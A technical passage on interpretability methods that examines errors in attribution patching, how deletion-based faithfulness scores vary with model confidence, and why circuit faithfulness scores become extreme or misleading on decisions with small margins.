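Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the factor p(1−p) but creates a different problem. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that the gradients of the logits can still change, so two models that behave identically can get very different explanations. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier. Every logit was given the same extra term, which depended on one corner of an internal layer. This badly distorted the heatmaps based on logits but left those based on probabilities unchanged.

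With more than two classes, the gradient of a probability also depends on the alternatives:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers. The explanation compares the chosen class with each other class and weights each comparison by the other class's probability. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, nearly all the weight falls on the second class. If they are 0.990, 0.006 and 0.004, the weight splits 60 to 40 between two very unlikely classes. The ranking of features then depends partly on the small difference between those two probabilities.

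The logit difference between two chosen answers avoids both problems. Any amount added equally to every logit cancels out, and the gradient has no p(1−p) factor. For a two-way choice, the logit difference is the log-odds. The researcher has to choose the rival answer, though, which is harder when a sentence has several plausible continuations.

Log-probability is another common choice. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds is 1−p, so it also vanishes as the chosen answer becomes certain. Lerma and Lucas tried it with Grad-CAM and, as expected, saw almost no difference from using the probability, because the two gradients differ only by a factor of p, which is the same for every feature. They recommend logits for methods whose gradients tend to vanish, and probabilities for methods that average along a path.

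Gradient methods fail on some targets however confident the model is. KL divergence measures how far a changed output distribution is from the original. Its minimum is zero, reached when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is always zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) notes that attribution patching can't use KL divergence for this reason.

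### The error in attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces a separate run for each component with one gradient calculation, a large saving when a 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of about a thousand tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Let M be the output being explained, a the original activation, and d the change that the patch makes to it. The true effect is

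$$M(a+d) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and the second term is usually the largest part of the error. The second term is quadratic, so doubling the change quadruples it. It depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves. The bound on the remainder grows with the cube of the change.

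Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define a reliability score that compares the quadratic term with the estimate:

$$R = \frac{|d^\top H d|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot d|}$$

A score near 0 suggests an accurate estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

The formula gives a simple result for a two-way choice if the output is the probability and the patch changes the log-odds directly, by an amount δ. The first derivative is p(1−p) and the second is p(1−p)(1−2p), so

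$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,|1-2p|\,\delta^2}{p(1-p)\,|\delta|} = \frac{|1-2p|\,|\delta|}{2}$$

The relative second-order error is zero at an exact tie and grows with confidence. The same steps give p|δ|/2 for log-probability and zero for log-odds. For a patch that changes the log-odds by 1, the figures are:

| Quantity explained | Gradient at p = 0.5 | Gradient at p = 0.99 | Relative error at p = 0.5 | Relative error at p = 0.99 |
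|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0% | 49% |
| Log-probability | 0.50 | 0.01 | 25% | 50% |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The largest failures involve components that a confident decision depends on. Suppose patching one component lowers the log-odds by 6. A probability of 0.99 then falls to 0.20, which reverses the decision, but attribution patching predicts a fall only to 0.93. The second-order formula is also unreliable for such a large change. Even at an exact tie, higher-order errors remain. Lowering the log-odds by 2 from a tie reduces the probability by 0.38, but the estimated reduction is 0.50.

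This derivation covers only the final output function, which converts log-odds into a probability. It assumes the patch's effect on the log-odds is known, but in a real network, attribution patching has to estimate that effect too.

### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output as a function of that neuron. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

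Their comparison of target quantities also suggests that the final output function is a minor source of error. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the average relative error was 41% for both probability and log-probability, 39% for the logit difference and 33% for the raw logit, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. But single neurons change the output very little, and the error from the output function grows with the size of the change, so this error could matter more for larger components.

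One attention head in GPT-2 shows how much this can distort an explanation. Zhang and Wang had the model choose the right name to end a sentence in which one of two people, Mary or John, gives the other a drink. The head, which detects repeated words, had a true effect of 0.77, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was a clear warning that this estimate could be wrong.

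In general, the score separates good estimates from bad ones less clearly. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 picked out 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were that far off.

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to correct the estimate. They get it by differentiating the gradient along the direction of the patch, which takes about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct the estimate at each one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The output was the log-probability of the correct token.

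| Task | Model | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Completing a fact | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

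The one-step correction made Pythia-410M worse because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation. On the factual task, even five steps hardly helped. The theoretical bound on the remaining error is 25 times smaller with five steps than with one, but the error in Gemma-2-2B fell only from 43% to 41%. Integrated gradients with ten steps also left an error of 41%. So most of the error on factual prompts doesn't behave like the smooth curvature the theory describes. The paper's headline reductions of 72% to 90% refer to the median error over all attention heads, many of which have little effect on the output.

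Another common remedy is to average gradients along a path between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that a gradient at a single point can understate an important connection where the output is locally flat, and that averaging reduces this problem. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that a fixed straight path can still run through flat regions, and adjusts the path to avoid them. Zhang and Wang object that the usual fast version changes every component at once, so its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with others.

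Errors also persist when the target is a logit difference. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*). They measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this made the average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to measure exactly the components that looked most important.

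### Saturated attention

An earlier diagnosis focused on attention heads, which let a language model draw on previous tokens. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each available token, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) showed that attribution patching can miss important queries and keys when these weights are saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1. If only one key changes, the gradient of its weight w with respect to its score is w(1−w), which is small when w is saturated. A patch could cut a weight from 0.99 to 0.20 while the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06.

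The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses a gradient for the rest of the network. This takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. On Pythia-12B, the largest model tested, AtP\* found many of the components that had been missed before.

Attention saturation can cause errors in gradient methods on close decisions as well as confident ones, because a head's attention can be saturated even when the model's output is uncertain. An attention weight measures how much one head attends to a token in the prompt, while the output probability measures how likely a token is to come next. One head could put 99% of its weight on "Mary" and another 99% on "John", leaving the model split between the two names. A model could also give one answer almost all of the probability because many heads with spread-out attention each add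 a little support.

It is also unclear how much of the error attention saturation explains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes GIM, a method whose developers consider saturation a major cause of failure in language models. GIM softens the attention weights when calculating gradients. Zhang and Wang found that GIM increased the error for the most important heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, though they note that its developers aimed for faithful circuits rather than accurate scores for single components.

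Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation as a second cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total to 0.01, so the component appears unimportant. AtP\* counters this by repeating the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. Averaging over many prompts also reduces cancellation, because it depends heavily on the prompt, but a reviewer who needs to explain one decision can't average over prompts.

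### Patching error has not been plotted against confidence

No published study appears to measure whether attribution-patching error rises or falls with the confidence of a full language model's output. Zhang and Wang group their results by the size of the patch and of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues chose single prompts on which Pythia-410M predicted the next token well, including a pair of otherwise random passages, so those tests provide little evidence about close decisions.

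The arithmetic gives a firm prediction only for the last step, the output function. If the target is a probability or log-probability, this step adds a relative error that grows with confidence, and using the logit difference instead removes it. The rest of the network adds a larger error, which could be worse on either confident or uncertain prompts. Confident prompts may saturate more internal components, while prompts with conflicting evidence may have more effects that nearly cancel.

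## Whether faithfulness scores can be compared across confidence levels

To find out whether a tool becomes less faithful as the model becomes less certain, researchers need a faithfulness score that means the same thing at every level of confidence. Most use scores based on deleting features, which don't meet that requirement because they depend on how strongly the features influence the model and how high its output was to begin with. Both tend to change with confidence.

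### How deletion tests work

A deletion test uses an explanation to predict how the model's output will change when features are removed. If a tool ranks income as the most important feature, removing income should change the output more than removing any other feature. The tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a baseline value, such as the average income, and runs the model again. The tester then replaces the second feature as well, the third, and so on until none of the original input is left. Plotting the output against the share of features removed gives a deletion curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it counts as greater faithfulness. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) follows a typical procedure for images, with 100 steps, the dataset's average colour as the baseline, and the probability of the chosen class as the output.

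An insertion test works the other way. It starts from the baseline and restores the top-ranked features first, so a larger area is better. Other tests average the fall in the output instead of measuring an area. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define this average for N features as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } i \text{ features})\big]$$

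When the most important features are removed first, this score is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. A simple removal test stops after removing one or a few features.

Faithfulness scores depend on the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that this happens even for linear models, where integrated gradients gets the best possible score if deletion sets a feature to zero, but the plain gradient does if deletion adds uniform noise. The classifier also confidently recognised some class in most images that contained only the baseline, so the baseline isn't neutral.

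Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with thousands of scattered grey pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the damage rather than the missing information. Picard and colleagues found that baselines that removed more information also made the images less natural. If the damage alone shifts the log-odds by 0.2, that is about 7% of a true effect of 3 but 67% of a true effect of 0.3. The same damage therefore distorts the score far more when the evidence is weak.

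One response is to retrain the model on the damaged data and see how much accuracy it loses. But this tests a new model, whose confidence on any given input may differ from that of the model being explained. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, also found that removing the features with the highest attributions first leaves behind features that count against the decision, and the retrained model can learn from them. Inputs with conflicting evidence have strong features of this kind, so their scores are probably distorted the most.

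### Exact explanations with different scores

Suppose a model adds up the contributions of three features in log-odds, the baseline contributes nothing, and a tool reports every contribution exactly. The table gives the scores for three inputs.

| | 3, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 3, −1.5, −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before removal | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fall in log-odds without the top feature (higher is better) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
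| Fall in probability without the top feature (higher is better) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Insertion area minus deletion area (higher is better) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Removing the top feature lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's contribution. Measured by this drop, the explanation of the 62% prediction scores a tenth as high as the other two, although all three are perfect. The conflicting input at 50% scores as high as the input at 99%, so the score depends on the size of the contributions and not on the model's confidence.

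Ranking the first two inputs by the area under the deletion curve reverses their order. The confident prediction appears to have the worst explanation because its curve starts at 0.99, while the curve for the input with weak evidence never rises above 0.62. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does, reverses the order again. A researcher could therefore report that explanations get better or worse with confidence, depending on the score they chose.

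Some tests record whether the decision changes instead of how far the output moves. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses such a score for language models, to make the evaluation more robust. But the decision flips after a drop of only 0.04 in log-odds for the loan applicant at 51%, compared with 4.60 for the applicant at 99%. Scores based on flips will therefore be biased towards explanations of close decisions.

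Factors other than confidence also distort these scores. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models that both output 1.0 for the same input. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Exact explanations score 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature. Overlapping evidence also lowers the score, because removing one of two features changes nothing if either is enough for the decision. Tests that delete steps from a model's written reasoning have a similar flaw. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out that a model is scored "unfaithful" if it can work out the missing step again.

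### The removal test on uncertain inputs

Mikriukov and colleagues used a removal test to check whether SHAP explanations are less faithful when epistemic uncertainty is high. They compared the 50 inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest, and 50 chosen at random. For each input, they replaced one to five of the top SHAP features with the median of the training data and measured the mean squared change in log-odds. The log-odds changed much more for the low-uncertainty inputs than for the other two groups, and barely changed for the high-uncertainty inputs. They concluded that explanations of uncertain predictions don't reliably identify the important features.

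That conclusion doesn't follow, because small influences would produce the same result even if every explanation were exact. Because the score squares the shifts, influences ten times as large give a score a hundred times as high. For example, shifts of 3 and 0.3 become 9 and 0.09.

Conflicting evidence can also produce small shifts when more than one feature is removed. Removing the features of the confident example one by one gives total shifts of 3, 4 and 5. For the conflicting example, the totals are 3, 1.5 and 0, because the later removals reverse the shift from the first.

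Using log-odds probably adds to the gap. Mikriukov and colleagues chose log-odds to avoid saturation. This suits logistic regression, which adds up evidence in log-odds, but most of their later experiments used random forests, which average probabilities. If removing a feature lowers a forest's probability by 0.09, the log-odds fall by 2.40 from a starting probability of 0.99 but by only 0.36 from 0.55. After squaring, the confident case counts 44 times as much. If a forest outputs exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to set a cut-off, and the average may depend heavily on where it is.

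The published result fits two interpretations, and removing random features from the uncertain inputs as a control would have helped distinguish them. The "random" group contained random inputs, so it did not provide this control. If removing random features had changed the output as much as removing the top SHAP features, the explanations would have been uninformative. If it had changed the output much less, SHAP would have found the features that mattered, but their influence would have been small.

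Their separate check with columns of random noise is better designed because it measures a share of the total attribution, which stays the same if every attribution is multiplied by ten. Real features received a smaller share for uncertain inputs in both random forests and logistic regressions, across several ratios of noise columns to real ones.

But if the model really uses the noise columns, weak evidence reduces the real features' share of the attribution even when SHAP is exact. If the absolute values of the noise contributions add up to 0.5 for a typical input, the real features receive 91% of the attribution for the confident example (5 out of 5.5), 50% for the weak evidence (0.5 out of 1.0) and 92% for the conflicting evidence (6 out of 6.5). This is close to what should happen in a logistic regression, where a noise column has the same weight at every level of confidence.

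### Weak detections that look better explained

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The study examined one fixed detector, YOLOv8s, on two sets of driving footage, PIE and JAAD. Florez-Zela divided the correctly detected pedestrians in each set into three equal groups by confidence, fixing the boundaries before computing any explanations, and then took 100 detections from each group, or 300 per dataset.

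The main explanation method, D-RISE, hides random parts of the image 2,000 times and assigns more importance to regions that are visible when the detection is strong. Florez-Zela applied it to a crop around each pedestrian. He measured detection strength as the model's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its new box and the original. He deleted the highlighted pixels in 25 steps and calculated the area under the resulting detection-strength curve.

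| Dataset | Confidence group | Detection strength | Deletion area (lower is better) | Area ÷ strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD | Low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

A deletion curve that starts low has little area under it, so weak detections can score as more faithful even if their explanations are no better. For D-RISE, the area had a rank correlation with initial detection strength of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. The correlation was also 0.74 for EigenCAM, a much simpler method that doesn't hide any of the image, which suggests that it comes from the test rather than from D-RISE. Florez-Zela treats the trend across confidence groups as confounded and draws no conclusion about faithfulness from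 it.

The last column is the ratio of the group averages, which roughly shows how much of the trend comes from the starting point. In JAAD, the high-confidence group's raw area is about four times the low-confidence group's, but its ratio is only about 1.3 times as large. In PIE, the raw area is 2.4 times as large and the ratio is 1.1 times as large.

Grouping by the recorded confidence doesn't solve the problem. Within the low-confidence groups, the detector's confidence on the full frame was almost unrelated to the deletion area, but detection strength on the crop still correlated with it at 0.73 and 0.80. Cropping had changed the detector's output, so the deletion curve didn't start at the confidence used to group the pedestrians.

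The distortion can be much larger for detectors and language models than for the bank's model. In a two-way classifier, the chosen class starts at 0.5 or above even in a near-tie, so starting scores differ by at most a factor of two. But a detector can report a pedestrian with a score of only 0.05, and a language model's most likely next token can have a probability of 0.1.

### Rescaling by the output

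The simplest correction is to divide the deletion area by the initial output. This suits a detector, whose output should fall to zero as the pedestrian disappears. However, Florez-Zela found this correction unstable for weak detections. A stray response that adds 0.01 to the area raises the corrected score by about 0.01 when the initial output is 0.8, but by 0.5 when the initial output is 0.02.

For a two-way classifier, this correction is wrong even at moderate outputs, because the probability falls to 0.5, not zero, when none of the input is left. The correction changes the areas for the three exact explanations from 0.79, 0.55 and 0.24 to 0.79, 0.88 and 0.49, so the weak-evidence explanation now looks worse than the confident one instead of better.

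Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, correct for both ends of the scale. One of their models detected personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia, and it predicted "no attack" even when given no text at all. An explanation that highlighted nothing therefore seemed perfectly sufficient for that verdict. To account for this, they divide the fall in the output by the largest fall that the model's own habits allow:

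$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{input without the highlighted part})}{p(\text{full input}) - p(\text{empty input})}$$

Carton and colleagues limit the corrected score to between 0 and 1. The correction works for two of the exact explanations when it is calculated in log-odds. Removing the top feature lowers the log-odds by 3 out of 5 for the confident prediction and by 0.3 out of 0.5 for the one with weak evidence, so both score 0.6. In probabilities, which Carton and colleagues used, the scores are 0.23 and 0.59, because the confident prediction is saturated.

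For the conflicting evidence, the calculation is 3/0, which is undefined. The score also fails for near-ties. If the contributions are 3, −1.5 and −1.4, the total is 0.1, and removing the top feature gives a score of 30, which the limit reduces to 1. Any feature that contributes more than 0.1 would also score 1, so the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a poor one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same kind of rescaling to whole deletion curves for models that reason about images and text, and its denominator is also zero when the full and fully deleted inputs give the same output.

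These failures occur when the model gives nearly the same output for an input as for the empty input. This happens at 50% only if the model also gives the empty input 50%. If the model gives an empty form a 7% chance of default, the score's denominator is close to zero for confident approvals near 7%, but it causes no problem at 51%.

Rescaling also doesn't make a poor test good. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measured how reliably different scores preferred real explanations to random ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Normalised comprehensiveness averaged 0.39, and normalised sufficiency, which tests whether the highlighted words are enough by themselves, averaged 0.35. New versions that account for each word's assigned importance reached 0.53 and 0.46.

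### Matching inputs and comparing ranks

Another option is to compare only inputs with similar initial outputs. Florez-Zela sorted detections from both datasets into five bands of detection strength. For strengths between 0.2 and 0.8, the D-RISE deletion areas were 0.034 to 0.048 larger in PIE than in JAAD, so explanations appeared less faithful in PIE even for similarly strong detections. Below 0.2, the difference was only 0.005 and not statistically significant. There were fewer detections from PIE in that band, and the areas were all close to zero, so they couldn't differ by much.

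Matching on confidence suits a comparison between datasets, but it can't show whether explanations get worse as confidence falls, because it holds confidence constant. It could help with a narrower question, such as whether weak evidence and conflicting evidence lead to different errors in predictions that are all near 50%.

Scores based on rank avoid the problem of scale more directly. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied explanations of deepfake detectors across 20 programs that generate fake faces. He first used deletion curves, which ordered the cases by faithfulness in the reverse of the order given by every other measure he tried. Where a detector performed well, its scores were close to 1, which compressed the curves. He therefore divided each image into 64 patches, removed one patch at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between a patch's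 importance in the explanation and the effect of removing it. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the detector's ability to tell real faces from fake ones (correlation 0.94).

For a two-way classifier, saturation can't change this score much, because all the single-patch effects start from the same output and keep their order whether the researcher uses probabilities or log-odds. Biswas says the problem cannot arise by construction. But the score still depends on the effects being large enough to measure. Suppose the true effects of the patches have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the unnatural edges of the removed patches add unrelated changes with a standard deviation of 0.05. An exact explanation then has an ordinary correlation of about 0.89 with the measured effects. If the true effects are ten times smaller and the unrelated changes stay the same size, the correlation falls to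 about 0.20. A detector that finds little evidence in a face may therefore get a low score even if its explanation is correct. The result of 0.94 also measures a detector's accuracy on a whole group of images, and doesn't measure how faithful its explanations are for the images it is uncertain about.

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a check that ignores the size of the effect. It removes the feature with the largest attribution and tests only whether the output moves in the direction implied by the attribution's sign. All three exact explanations pass. When the evidence is weak, though, the damage can determine the direction. If a feature contributes 0.05 and the damage adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.05, a correct explanation fails about 16% of the time. If the feature contributes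 3, it practically never fails.

### Scoring against random and best-possible rankings

A random ranking seems a natural zero point for faithfulness scores, but a shared zero doesn't put them on the same scale. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) argues that common scores don't clearly distinguish random explanations from others, and introduces a score whose expected value is zero for random explanations. Removing a random feature lowers the log-odds by an average of 1.67 in the confident example and 0.17 in the weak-evidence example. Subtracting these averages from the drop caused by removing the top feature in each example leaves 1.33 and 0.13, so the tenfold difference remains. Dividing each drop by its average gives 1.8 for both examples, but this fails for the conflicting evidence, where the average is zero.

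Edin and colleagues fix both ends of the scale for each input. They search for the orders of removal that give the highest and lowest possible averages, and then calculate how far the explanation's score lies between them:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

In log-odds, the possible scores run from 2.67 to 4.00 for the confident example, from 0.27 to 0.40 for the weak evidence, and from −1.50 to 1.50 for the conflicting evidence. Each exact explanation is at the top of its range, so it scores 1 after the correction. This is the only correction described here that puts all three explanations on the same scale while still measuring how well the whole ranking matches the effects of removal.

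The limits differ widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. The limits also varied between inputs to the same model. On most of the datasets tested, normalisation changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods. On a news dataset, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Raw scores may therefore be good enough to compare two tools on the same set of uncertain inputs, but they can't be used to compare one tool's results on uncertain and confident inputs.

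The correction is still unreliable when the range between the highest and lowest scores is narrow. A change of 0.05 caused by unnatural inputs moves the normalised score by about 4 percentage points for the confident example and 38 for the weak-evidence one. If every feature contributes equally, the highest and lowest scores are equal and the normalised score is undefined, whatever the model's confidence. For a weak detection with an initial output of 0.02, the best and worst curves usually both lie between 0 and 0.02. Switching to log-odds would widen the range, but a detector that no longer detects the pedestrian outputs exactly zero, which has no finite log-odds.

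The best-scoring ranking isn't necessarily the most faithful, either. A search over many removal orders can find combinations that score well because of how the model reacts to unnatural inputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion curve directly and found that black images with no content could produce high confidence. A faithful explanation could then get a low normalised score because it is compared with a ranking that benefits from such reactions.

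Finding the limits also takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is practical only for very short texts, since even 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues use a faster search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The search took about ten minutes per 512-token text on BERT, a small language model. Keeping five orders at each step was enough for most datasets, but the news dataset needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues used the normalised scores to compare models and attribution methods but didn't break the scores down by confidence, so their results don't show whether explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful.

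## Whether circuits explain decisions with a small margin

Researchers test a circuit much as they test a feature attribution, by removing parts of the computation and checking how the output changes. The standard score divides by the size of a change in the model's output, so it can take absurd values when that change is small. Many of these values result from the small divisor rather than a poor circuit. But circuits also reproduce the model's close decisions less often than its clear ones, and changing the score wouldn't fix that.

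### Finding and testing a circuit

One of the most studied tasks is completing a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down, John handed a cup to". The right answer is "Mary", and the margin is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The researcher pairs this clean prompt with an altered one in which a third person, Paul, hands over the cup. Nothing in the altered prompt favors "Mary" over "John", so the margin there should be near zero.

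The researcher then scores every connection with activation patching, or with attribution patching, which adds errors. The connections with the largest scores form the circuit.

To test the circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but holds every connection outside the circuit at its value from the altered prompt. Only the circuit can then respond to the difference between the two prompts. If M is the full model's margin, the circuit's faithfulness is

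$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{altered})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{altered})}$$

Faithfulness is the change that the circuit produces by itself divided by the full change. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full change, and 0 means it reproduces none of it. The ratio can also exceed 1 or be negative.

If a circuit's output is always off by 0.4, its faithfulness score is worse when the full change is smaller. When the full change is 4.0 and the circuit gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9, which is above the 0.8 that *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes as the usual target. When the full change is 0.1 and the circuit gives 0.5, its faithfulness is 5. Unfaithfulness, the distance from a perfect score of 1, is 0.1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

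### Extreme scores on single prompts

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues investigated why faithfulness varies so much between prompts. They tested two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks: matching a verb to its subject, choosing the right name, and completing a range of years with a later year. Their main example used GPT-2 small and sentences that begin like "The books from the shops". They found a separate circuit of about 826 connections for each sentence, so averaging over sentences couldn't explain a poor score.

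Most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but for one sentence it reached 20. On the same sentence, a circuit of only 31 connections scored 0.27 and a larger one scored about 80, so including more of the model apparently made the explanation far worse.

Wu and colleagues then found that unfaithfulness correlated negatively with the size of the full change, and that the extreme scores came from sentences where the full change was close to zero. When they measured only the gap between the circuit's output and the model's, without dividing by the full change, the correlation became positive. A gap of 0.2 on a full change of 0.01 would produce a score of 20, so a score that high didn't mean that the circuit's output was far from the model's.

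The pattern generally held for both models, all three tasks and a range of circuit sizes, but many of the individual correlations weren't statistically significant. On the task with years, the gap rose and then fell as the full change grew, so the researchers excluded the top 30% of the range from the second correlation.

Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit of fixed size does worse, relative to the full change, when that change is small. Their method scores each connection by its contribution to the output, and the scores across any complete cut through the network add up to the full change. In a sentence with a large full change, the strongest connections contribute much more than in a sentence with a small one, while the rest contribute only slightly more. They call this selective contribution scaling.

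Suppose the connections outside the circuit have a total influence of 0.4 on every sentence. For a sentence where the connections inside the circuit have a total influence of 4.0, the circuit captures 91% of the total. For one where they have a total influence of 0.2, it captures only 33%. The circuit leaves out the same amount each time, but that amount is a larger share of the total when the influence inside the circuit is weak.

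This account fits weak evidence better than conflicting evidence. If strong influences nearly cancelled, the full change would be small, but the omitted influences, and therefore the gap, could still be large. Wu and colleagues found smaller gaps on sentences with small changes, which suggests that strong conflict was rare in their data, perhaps because the sentences were short and built from a template.

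### When a small error reverses the answer

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". They are right that an extreme score doesn't show that the circuit's output is far from the model's. But someone reviewing a close decision wants to know why the model gave one answer rather than the other, so they have to compare the error with the margin. An error of 0.4 can reduce a margin of 4.0 to 3.6, which leaves the answer unchanged, but it can also reduce a margin of 0.1 to −0.3. In that case the circuit gives the other answer and can't explain why the model gave the one it did.

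*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the same relationship to prove that two very different circuits can both reproduce a model's answers. If leaving out part of the model changes each logit by at most ε, the gap between any two logits changes by at most 2ε. The top answer therefore stays the same if the margin is greater than 2ε, but may change if the margin is smaller.

So the extreme scores are partly an artefact of dividing by the full change, but they can also reflect a real problem. The two correlations suggest that the circuit's error shrinks as the full change shrinks, but less than in proportion. If the model is undecided on the altered prompt, the full change equals the margin, so high unfaithfulness means the error is large relative to the margin. The score doesn't show the direction of the error, though. With a true margin of 0.1, a circuit that gives 0.5 and one that gives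 −0.3 both have an unfaithfulness of 4, but only the second reverses the answer.

On many prompts the full change is a poor guide to the margin. In each row of this table, the circuit's margin on the clean prompt is 0.4 too low:

| Clean margin | Altered margin | Full change | Circuit's clean margin | Faithfulness | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −3 | No |
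| 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.6 | −3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −3.9 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 0.9 | No |

In the third row, the model is confident about both prompts, and the terrible score is harmless. In the last row, the altered prompt strongly favours the other answer, so the full change is large even though the clean decision is nearly a tie. The circuit scores a good 0.9 but still gives the wrong answer. The sentences about verbs can produce both cases, because their altered prompts call for the opposite verb form. Wu and colleagues sorted sentences by the full change, not the margin, so their results don't show how often a circuit reverses a close decision.

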